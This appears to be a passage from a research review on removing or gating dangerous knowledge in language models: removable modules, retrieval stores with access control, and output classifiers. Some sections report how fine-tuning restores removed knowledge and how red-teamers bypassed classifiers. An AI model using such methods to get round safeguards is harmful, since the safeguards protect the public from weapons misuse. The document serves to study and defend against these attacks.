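Roland and colleagues then trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private body of code. Each module had 49 million parameters, so the four increased the model's size in storage by about a quarter. Only the modules in use add to the computation needed to run it.

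GRAM came close to matching five separately filtered models, one trained on none of the four subjects and four trained on one subject each. With its module on, virology had a compute ratio of about 0.98. With a module off, the model was about as poor at that subject as a model that had never trained on it, and its general ability stayed close to the ordinary model's. Training the five filtered models took five times as much compute as training GRAM.

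To see whether the removal would last, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject:

512 × 1,024 tokens ≈ 0.5 million tokens

The researchers repeated the passages up to 200 times during training and kept the version of each model that predicted the subject best. GRAM and the filtered models resisted the attack about equally well, but it reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, the unlearning method used for comparison. MaxEnt trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly across all possible next tokens when given forbidden text.

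Half a million tokens is only 1.3% of the text on each subject in the training data, and O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say that a larger attack should partly restore knowledge of even filtered subjects. Their result shows that deleting a module does more than suppress the knowledge, but it doesn't show that deletion would stop someone with a good collection of papers and a few days of computing.

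Even so, the filtered models resisted attack longer here than in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. One likely reason is that Roland and colleagues trained every model on general scientific papers, converted in the same way as the dual-use papers, so an attacker gained little by teaching a model how papers are written.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The researchers repeated the test at seven model sizes, keeping dual-use text at 1% of general text. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models without a subject also fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, perhaps because small models improve mostly by learning general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models get more of their improvement from the subject itself.

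This is encouraging, but the comparison is always with a model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post about the work that bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer worried about a fixed level of danger, such as useful help with a particular weapon, can't assume the risk falls as the model grows.

Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the test was easier for them. The attack always used half a million tokens, while the training text on each subject grew with model size from about 2.4 million tokens to about 250 million. The attacker's text was therefore over a fifth as long as the original for the smallest model and about 0.2% as long for the largest. An attack that grew with the training data would be a fairer test.

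The evidence is also weaker for the two largest model sizes, with only one training run at each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on retained virology was unexpectedly high. The researchers attribute this to changing how they processed batches without showing the model less dual-use text to compensate.

### Adapters and separate models for approved users

There is a simpler way to build something similar. The developer pretrains one model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains an add-on for each sensitive subject. The usual add-on is a LoRA adapter, which approximates a change to a large table of weights with two much thinner tables. In the 800-million-parameter model, one table in an MLP layer measures 1,600 by 6,400, and the adapter had a width of 128:

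full table: 1,600 × 6,400 ≈ 10.2 million weights

adapter: 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) ≈ 1.0 million weights

The developer can also skip the adapter and fine-tune a full copy of the model for each group of approved users, which is O'Brien's plan. The table compares the options on the children's stories, using compute ratios. The attack here used about 33,000 tokens from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
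|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies of a filtered model | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Adapters and full copies had the lowest scores on removed topics, but they were worse at general stories. Roland and colleagues gave all the methods except filtering the same total compute, so training the adapters and copies left less for the base model. In the 800-million-parameter test, where dual-use text was a much smaller share of the training data, both did about as well as GRAM. Full copies gave the best results on retained story topics, but a separate copy for virology adds 800 million weights, compared with 49 million for a GRAM module.

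GRAM did better than adapters when one user needed several subjects. With all four modules on, its virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, whereas adding four adapters together lowered the scores in every category, including general text. GRAM never had all four modules on during training either, and the researchers don't yet know why it works better. The difference seems to come from how the methods train the add-ons rather than from the add-ons' shape, because the results hardly changed when the researchers built GRAM with adapters in place of its usual modules, at 100 million parameters.

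For a developer with a single sensitive subject, the adapter looks like the better choice because the developer can add it to an existing filtered model without changing pretraining. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that building GRAM into a production system would take significant effort. However, their tests may overstate how well adapters perform, because adapters have limited room for new knowledge and had to learn from only 40 million tokens per subject.

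### When labels are missing

So far, GRAM's main advantage over filtering is its lower cost. It may also remove knowledge more thoroughly when the labels are incomplete. If the labels miss the baker's post, filtering leaves it in the general text and the whole model learns from it. Gradient routing can still steer some of that knowledge into the removable weights.

Roland and colleagues tested this with models of 400 million parameters by discarding the labels on half of the training data. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM turned on the core and every module for that text and let them all learn from it. With all four modules deleted, GRAM had an average compute ratio of 0.60 on the dual-use subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. But GRAM scored slightly lower on general ability, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

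Shilov and colleagues measured the same effect in a different way. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. That was 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the same English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens:

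leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns from dangerous text the filter misses as it does from any other text. With removable modules, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The proposed cause is called absorption. Training on labelled recipes first makes the biscuit module a specialist. When the model later trains on the baker's unlabelled post, most of what it learns goes into that module, which already handles such text. The core learns less from the post, so deleting the module also removes knowledge gained from it.

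Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. They took a trained SGTM model, removed the rules about which weights could change, and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights. Relative to the size of each group, Spanish text had the strongest effect on the weights reserved for Spanish, and English text on the others. But they had trained that model with perfect labels, so the test shows that a module attracts new text once it has specialised. It doesn't show that a module will specialise when many labels are missing. Roland and colleagues also treat absorption as a hypothesis.

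Real labelling errors may be harder to absorb. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, so the unlabelled half looked like the labelled half. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a post in which the baker uses slang and never mentions biscuits. The module might not recognise such a post either. The researchers list these errors as an open question.

### Separate switches for individual sources

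GRAM needs the developer to choose a few subjects in advance. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead makes each source removable, whether it is a single document or a cluster of related ones. Its method, NULLs, has a shared set of neurons that is always on and a large pool of "sink" neurons. Each source turns on its own random selection from the pool. The source's name is the random seed, so the developer doesn't have to store the selection.

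In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each article used 100 of the 8,000 sink neurons in each layer, so two articles would have 100 × 100 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 sinks per layer in common on average. Many other articles interfere with what the shared neurons learn about a one-off fact, but few interfere with what the article's own sinks learn. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which leaves little for the shared neurons to learn.

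Turning off an article's sinks removed most of the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. In another test, Ghosal and colleagues treated the Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's sinks turned off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never read them. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps.

NULLs suits requests to delete a particular document, such as a copyright claim. It suits dangerous subjects less well, because facts repeated across sources end up in the shared neurons. If the memo and the baker's post counted as separate sources, turning both off could leave the information about treacle in those neurons. The developer would have to group such sources before training, which again means finding them first.

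### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

REX, from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is for models that have already learned the dangerous subject, whereas all of the methods above have to start before that. It uses the structure of mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP layer into many small networks called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three open-weight models tested, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on.

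REX creates removable experts in three steps:

1. Count how often each expert handles hazardous text and general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, then weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text can use and change only the original experts. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.
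3. Cut out the copies, then use RMU on the remaining experts to suppress what is left.

The difference in the first step matters because some experts handle a large share of tokens on every subject. An expert that handles 12% of biology tokens and 2% of general ones is a better candidate than one that handles 30% and 29%. On Qwen3.5, the researchers kept the biology copies fixed in the second step, so the separation came from retraining the originals and the router.

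The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent. Fine-tuning means 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Copies cut out, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Copies cut out, then RMU (REX) | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the copies back in, then cut again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| REX, fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
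| Standard RMU | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| Standard RMU, fine-tuned | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

The copies hold much of the hazardous knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so approved users would lose little. In a check on Intern-S2, removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely changed the score.

Jin and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning raised REX's score from 32.4% to 42.8% and RMU's from 44.1% to 78.3%. To get the 42.8%, they put the copies back before fine-tuning, so that the router could send biology-related text to them, and cut them out again afterwards. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but people who download the released model don't have the copies. Their position is closer to the test in which the model was fine-tuned without the copies, where Qwen3.5 reached 63.0%, with about two-thirds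 of the original model's lead over guessing.

That figure almost equals the 62.9% that Qwen3.5 scored with the copies cut out and no RMU. The same is true of Intern-S2, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning undid nearly all of RMU's additional effect on both models. The fine-tuning data left out the life sciences, so it couldn't have taught the models much of the missing biology, and most of what came back must already have been in the remaining weights. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed no such recovery after fine-tuning on harmless text.

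Jin and colleagues didn't test REX against fine-tuning on hazardous text, which an attacker trying to restore the knowledge would use. Such an attacker could therefore expect Qwen3.5 to score at least 63.0%. REX did better on cybersecurity, where fine-tuning without the copies raised Qwen3.5's score from 28.2% to only 35.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

The public version of the model also loses a good deal of legitimate scientific knowledge. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% across ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, and from 81.7% to 79.0% across all other subjects.

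### What stands in the way of wider use

The same difficulty affects modules trained from the start. GRAM's virology module was trained on virology papers, not just dangerous ones, so switching it off also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need. Training a narrower module would require more specific labels, and even those may not be enough. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

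It is also unclear what the GRAM and SGTM results mean for real misuse. The models were too small to usefully test for dangerous abilities, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Jin and colleagues used much larger models but relied on WMDP instead of realistic tasks.

Nobody knows yet how post-training would affect GRAM. Teaching a model to follow instructions could spread a module's knowledge into the core or make the core depend on the module. The REX results are somewhat reassuring because the separation partly survived instruction training when the removable experts stayed in place. But REX was tested with only one fine-tuning recipe, which included no biology and no reinforcement learning, which developers also use in post-training.

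Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and says it isn't sure it ever will. Shilov and colleagues expect that deleting the reserved weights, like filtering, would not stop a model from using dangerous information in its input.

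## Supplying knowledge from outside through retrieval

Neither filtering the training data nor deleting a module stops a model from using information in its input, so a developer can keep knowledge out of the model and still supply it to selected users. The public gets a model that never learned the biscuit recipe, while the memo is kept in a document store that the server searches only when a company baker asks. Fetching documents and adding them to a model's input is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Most developers use it to make answers more accurate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could also use it to control access, by opening databases of dual-use knowledge only to trusted users.

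This only works if the weights lack the knowledge. Locking up the memo achieves little if the model has already read it in pretraining.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a baker asks how much of the secret ingredient to order for 5,000 biscuits.

1. The baker signs in, and the server looks up the role attached to the account.
2. The server turns the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the stored passages with the most similar lists. It searches only the passages that the baker's role allows.
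3. The server copies the best matches, including a paragraph of the memo, into the model's input.
4. The model reads that a batch of 100 biscuits takes 200 grams of black treacle, and answers that the baker needs 10 kilograms.
5. The server checks the answer against the baker's permissions, sends it, and logs the account, the question, the passages and the answer.

The model calculated the answer using a fact from the memo. If a member of the public asks the same question, the search skips the memo, so the model's answer is only a guess.

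When a baker leaves, the company closes the account, which ends the baker's access at once. With the shared key in *SudoLM*, the developer would have to retrain the model to do the same. The company can also correct or delete the memo, and an auditor can use the log to list everyone who received the paragraph. But nobody can take back an answer that a baker has already read, and the log doesn't show whom the baker told.

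### How document stores leak

Checking the user's permissions before the search is safest, because a model can't reveal a document it never received, however cleverly someone words the question. If the server gives the model everything and tells it to respect each user's role, the protection depends on how reliably the model does so.

*ARBITER* (2025) tests that judgment by using language models, guided by a few examples, to check questions and answers against a user's role. On a set of invented roles, it enforced access correctly only 85% of the time. That error rate might be acceptable in a second check, but not in the only safeguard for hazardous biological knowledge. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) studies database queries, where software can verify permissions by fixed rules, and compares relying on the model with adding a separate verification step.

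Restricted knowledge can leak even when there is a strict check before the search. *Permit* (2026) lists retrieval errors, misclassified material and the model's ability to recombine or infer information as ways it can get past fixed rules. For example, someone might file a copy of the memo in a folder that all staff can read. A delivery driver might also have access to the supplier's invoices and the baking calendar, which together show that treacle arrives the day before every ginger biscuit run. Neither document contains the recipe, but a model that reads both can work out the ingredient.

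Permissions apply to individual documents, but someone may be able to infer a secret by combining several documents that each look harmless. This matters for a scientific store, where nobody can check every combination of papers. These studies describe how leaks happen, but the 85% figure in *ARBITER* measures decisions on artificial data, so it doesn't show how often a store in real use leaks restricted material.

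### Models built to look facts up

Most RAG systems add documents to an ordinary model, which keeps whatever it learned in pretraining. Some researchers have instead tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces the idea through systems such as RETRO, which used a large datastore to match models with more parameters, and Atlas, which let developers update its documents separately from the model.

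*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to copyright. The researchers trained the weights only on text with little legal risk, such as permissively licensed material, and put riskier text in a datastore. As SILO writes, it finds passages in the datastore that resemble the text so far, sees which token came next in each, and mixes the result with its own prediction:

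p = λ × p_store + (1 − λ) × p_model

Suppose the model alone gives "treacle" a probability of 0.02, the stored memo raises p_store to 0.8, and λ, the weight on the datastore, is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.41. If the company deletes the memo and p_store falls to 0.02, the mixture also falls to 0.02. Without the datastore, SILO predicted text poorly on subjects missing from its training data. Adding the datastore closed much, and sometimes all, of the gap between SILO and a model trained on everything.

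SILO consults its datastore constantly, whereas Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to decide when to look something up. The models are called LMLMs, which first stood for "large memory" and later for "limited memory" language models. The researchers used a language model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and stored these as 54.6 million entries of the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (ginger biscuit, secret ingredient) → black treacle.

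During pretraining, the LMLM reads each marked value, but the loss excludes it, so training does little to make the model memorise it. The model does learn to write the query that comes before the value. General knowledge stays in the weights. For example, the model learns that Napoleon had a mother but looks up her name.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the rigid format. Each entry is a short piece of text linked to its source document, so a developer could find and delete everything that came from the memo. The model produces one special token instead of writing a query, and the server uses the model's internal activity at that point to search the store. The main store, built from Wikipedia, has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that adds web pages has about 2.2 billion.

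A small model couldn't hold this many facts anyway. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a related method for users who already have their own knowledge base, cites an estimate that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. For a Co-LMLM model with 360 million parameters, that gives:

2 × 360 million ÷ 240 million entries = 3 bits per entry

Three bits are enough to choose between eight options, but not to record a name or a date.

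### What stayed in the weights

The table shows scores on tests of factual knowledge, in percent, for models with 360 million parameters trained on web text. TriviaQA and PopQA consist of short questions, and those in PopQA are mostly about obscure subjects. In T-REx, the model completes a factual statement. FactScore is the share of claims in a model-written biography that a trusted source supports.

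| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM with its store | 36.9 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM without its store | 9.2 | 17.3 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues take the large drop from the second row to the third as evidence that knowledge has moved out of the weights. But access control depends on how much less the weights hold than an ordinary model's would, which is the difference between the first and third rows. Between those rows, the TriviaQA score halved, but the PopQA score hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues' largest model shows a similar pattern. With its database off, it still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model, and they acknowledge that some knowledge remains.

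Some of these answers may be good guesses, such as inferring a nationality from a name. Others may come from facts that the annotation missed. For example, if nobody marks the treacle in the baker's post, the model trains on it like any other word. The scores could also understate what the weights hold, because both models learned to look facts up and may do badly when answering without their stores. Fine-tuning them on unrelated facts, as Deeb and Roger did with unlearned models, would help show how much knowledge the scores miss.

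Deleting entries worked well on TOFU, the test with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries covering 5% of the data, or 200 of the 4,000 questions. A statistical test then found no difference between the model's answers about the forgotten authors and those of a model that had never learned about them, and other knowledge was unaffected. NPO, the unlearning method used for comparison, made the model less useful. The test result doesn't show that there is no difference, but deleting entries is simpler than any unlearning method that leaves the facts in the weights.

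Both kinds of model did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding, and better on most tests of facts. They still make mistakes when looking things up. Most of Co-LMLM's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and forcing it to search before answering raised some scores by up to 9.3 points. Zhao and colleagues' model has to write out every query, which slows training and use. Co-LMLM needs only one extra token per lookup, plus the time to read the retrieved text, though building the store requires a large one-time computation.

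All of these models are tiny, and their facts are mostly encyclopedic. An entry can hold a short fact but not an explanation of why a procedure fails. Zhao and colleagues say that ordinary RAG suits long or unstructured material better, so a store for virologists would probably hold whole papers, with a filtered model to read them.

### Facts and skills

A document can supply a model with a fact but may not give it a skill. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) offer a harmless test of this in *Introducing talkie*. They trained models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, only on English text from before 1931, so the models should never have seen a computer program. They then put a few Python programs in the input, asked for new ones, and gave each model 100 attempts at each problem.

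The models solved some problems, but every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow, and models trained on the modern web did much better.

This is an extreme case because programming was entirely new to these models. A filtered modern model would still know how to program, which creates the opposite problem for computer security. Finding and exploiting a software flaw takes much the same skill as ordinary debugging, so moving security manuals into a locked store would leave much of the ability in the weights. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien says it is plausibly difficult to filter out offensive security knowledge without harming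 other software engineering skills, but adds that biology had seemed difficult too.

Retrieval therefore suits subjects where the danger lies in particular facts. Approved users who want a skill may need a separate model trained further on the removed text, as in O'Brien's plan. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement and expect the further training to be fairly efficient, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training.

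### Giving filtered models the document

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use dangerous material in their input. They took 1,000 paper abstracts from the collection that accompanies WMDP and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Experts should know the answers, and non-experts should find the questions hard without the abstracts but trivial with them. They tested each model twice, once with only the questions (closed-book) and once with the abstracts as well (open-book).

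The filtered models did well on the open-book test. Filtering had kept them from learning the subject, but they could still use text about it. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking, which disrupts the processing of text on the subject, often failed even when given the answer.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and also gave them the abstracts. No defence they tested withstood the combined attack. This is unsurprising, because fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, and an abstract supplies the knowledge that filtering removed. But the questions were easy for anyone who had the abstract, so the test measures reading comprehension and doesn't show whether a filtered model could turn a stack of papers into a workable plan.

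This reading ability makes a locked store useful for a hosted model. A virologist can get help with a restricted paper from a model that knows little about the subject. Circuit breaking would stop the model from reading the paper, even for the virologist. A host might solve this by switching circuit breaking off for approved users, since O'Brien and colleagues built their version as an adapter, but they didn't test this.

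The same ability makes open web search a weakness. If the baker's post is still online and the model can search the web for anyone, locking up the memo protects very little. For the same reason, Wei expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research. A host that wants to keep its store closed must therefore also restrict what the model can find and read elsewhere.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool probably offers limited extra help, because a person could use the same tool directly. This argument is convincing when the answer is on one web page, but less so when the material is spread across fifty technical papers that a novice couldn't find or understand, because finding and explaining such material is what a good model does best.

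### Does monitoring make filtering redundant?

This gap leads to an argument against filtering at all. Even if a filter removed every dangerous fact and nothing else, the model could still look the facts up, so the developer would have to train it not to or monitor its searches and answers. If those controls work, they would also stop an unfiltered model from revealing the facts. If they fail, the filtered model can find the facts anyway, so the filter seems to add nothing in either case.

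The argument assumes that controls either work or fail as a whole, but real ones miss some requests and catch others. Suppose a monitor on answers misses 2% of dangerous requests, and a separate check on searches misses 10%. A model that already knows the material reveals it whenever the first monitor fails, or once in 50 attempts. A filtered model also has to get past the second:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or once in 500 attempts

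This tenfold gain depends on the two checks failing independently. If a wording that gets past one usually gets past the other, most of the gain disappears. One advantage of searches for monitoring is that the server can record every query and document, whereas a model recalling a fact from its weights leaves no such record.

The argument also assumes that somebody is monitoring how the model is used. In a post about *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues note that suppressing knowledge is plausible only when users reach the model solely through interfaces the developer monitors. Nobody monitors a model that runs on a private computer, so its owner can extract a recipe that is stored in the weights. If the recipe isn't there, the owner first has to find a document that contains it.

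This reply is sound, but the same owner can also paste documents into the input, or combine them with fine-tuning, and no tested defence survived that combined attack. So for an open-weight model, filtering mainly hinders people who don't have the dangerous material and can't easily find it. The redundancy argument is much stronger for a hosted model with good monitoring, though it still doesn't show that filtering is useless.

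### Working out what was removed

A capable model might not need the document. A commenter on O'Brien's thread objected that a model could rebuild dangerous knowledge from general science, and that preventing this would mean removing the science or weakening the model's ability to reason. Ordinary text may also contain scattered traces of the missing subject, which would make it easier to rebuild.

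*UnUnlearning* (2024) uses an example about animals to illustrate the problem. Suppose a model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat. A developer removes the idea of a tiger but leaves "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. Anyone can then recover the idea of a tiger by combining the three that remain.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a stricter test of removal. Let K be everything the model knows, U the facts that a method removes and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The method has deeply unlearned a fact k only if:

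k cannot be deduced from K without U, using R

Suppose the model knows that a bakery's secret ingredient is black treacle, that the secret ingredient is the only syrup the bakery buys, and that the bakery buys black treacle. Removing the first fact isn't enough, because the other two imply it. The developer also has to remove one of those, which makes the model worse at answering ordinary questions about the bakery. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that common tests, including TOFU, don't check whether a model can work out a removed fact from the facts that remain. The good results from deleting database entries therefore don't rule out this problem.

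Experiments on whether models do this in practice give mixed results. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning. But it had already learned about Paris, so it had to recognise something familiar rather than discover something new.

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models were poor at combining facts they had learned separately in training, but could do it easily when the facts were in the input. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that writes out its reasoning can recall the facts one by one and may then be able to combine them as if they had been in the input. Models in late 2026 also reason far better than those in either study.

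A direct test would remove a subject from a strong model and ask the model to work it out again. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes such a test for mathematics but does not report a result. The developer would remove a theorem and everything that leads straight to it, give the model the basic assumptions, and use a proof checker to see whether the model can derive the theorem again. Levine and colleagues suggest asking models trained on old text to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. However, their 13-billion-parameter model knew some details of the Second World War because their filter had missed some newer text. A model that appears to rediscover an invention could therefore be repeating text it was trained on.

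Mathematics is also the easiest kind of knowledge to re-derive, because a proof needs no laboratory. Much practical knowledge comes from trial and error. A clever model might infer the treacle from a biscuit's colour and ingredient label, but it would struggle to infer that the dough splits unless it rests for exactly 50 minutes, if the bakers learned this only by ruining several batches. A locked store is therefore likely to protect such measured details better than conclusions a model can reach from general science.

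## Server-side classifiers and verified access, and their cost to legitimate users

A developer who hosts a model can check its answers before users see them. Because the check applies to the answer, it doesn't matter whether the model learned about the treacle in pretraining, read about it on a website or worked it out from an ingredient label. The model keeps all its knowledge, and the developer can allow some users to access it and not others. But the check also stops some people who have good reasons to ask.

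### Screening questions and answers

The usual check is a classifier, a second and often smaller model trained to recognise forbidden requests and answers. Anthropic described its version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution" of rules about what was harmful and what was allowed, and generated artificial training examples from it. For the biscuit company, the rules might forbid naming the secret ingredient but allow general questions about syrup. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifier, leaving the main model unchanged.

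That system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. The second could stop the answer partway through. Together they added 23% to the computing needed and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra computing and refusals made the system hard to use in practice.

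The old pair of classifiers was also weak because it read the request and the answer separately. The answer "200 grams per batch" reveals nothing unless the reader knows the question was about treacle. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Testers found serious bypasses about half as often with it, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

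To reduce computation, the researchers added a first check called a linear probe. It uses the model's internal activity, which the server already computes while the model writes. The probe multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and adds the results into a score. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not make a harmless answer look dangerous.

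If the probe's score is high enough, the server sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the server blocks any answer with a final score above 0. A question about treacle toffee might score 2 on the probe, because of the word "treacle", and −3 on the classifier, which has learned that toffee is harmless. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the answer goes through.

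The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two ordinary classifiers did, so each can make up for some of the other's errors.

Cunningham and colleagues tried the complete system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. It cost 3.5% as much to run as the researchers' own version of the old two-classifier design. If that version added 23% to the computing needed, as the original did, the new system adds less than 1%:

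0.23 × 0.035 ≈ 0.008

### How rare the bypasses were

Cunningham and colleagues offered outside testers rewards for getting past each system. The testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a bypass as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

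| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Running cost (old design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers found one high-risk bypass of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. No method produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

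This is a strong result for such a cheap system, but one bypass is too few to show that it is more secure than the others. If it had been exactly as leaky as the oldest design, which had 0.0187 high-risk bypasses per thousand attempts, the expected number would have been:

198 × 0.0187 ≈ 3.7

Testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards may also not have attracted the most capable attackers. Expert testers outside the reward scheme found methods that worked universally against the version with two classifiers in sequence, although this took automated tools and a lot of effort.

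The table also shows that the new design accounts for a small part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the old design had a refusal rate of just 0.073%.

Even a successful bypass can leave the attacker with a worse model. When the researchers tested two methods of the kind that had beaten the old design, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap suggests attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

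### Why a small error rate stops so many people

Suppose a host receives 10 million requests, of which ten are harmful, and its classifier raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers to that rate on a collection of chatbot conversations. The number of legitimate requests stopped is:

(10,000,000 − 10) × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Even if the classifier catches all ten harmful requests, only about one in a thousand of the requests it stops is harmful. The host can't reasonably ban everyone the classifier flags, and finding the ten by hand means reading 10,000 conversations. With half the false-alarm rate, the classifier would still stop 5,000 legitimate requests. The host could make the classifier more lenient, but then it might miss some of the harmful requests.

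The false alarms also fall unevenly. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to estimate that about 0.85% of requests concern pathogens. That would be 85,000 of the 10 million. In the extreme case where every false alarm falls on one of these requests, the share stopped is:

10,000 ÷ 85,000 ≈ 12%

A virologist who asks 50 questions a day would have about six wrongly blocked, while most other users would never notice the classifier. Real false alarms are more spread out, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An average over all traffic is therefore a poor guide to how often specialists are wrongly blocked.

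### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards around it. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is for security and life-science users whom Anthropic has vetted. In the biscuit case, the public and the company's bakers would use identical weights, but the server would apply stricter rules to the public.

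A flagged Fable request usually gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. In most Claude applications, cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Companies that connect through the API have to set up this fallback themselves. With the fallback, users whose requests are flagged by mistake still get some help. But attackers may get help too, so the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model and its safeguards.

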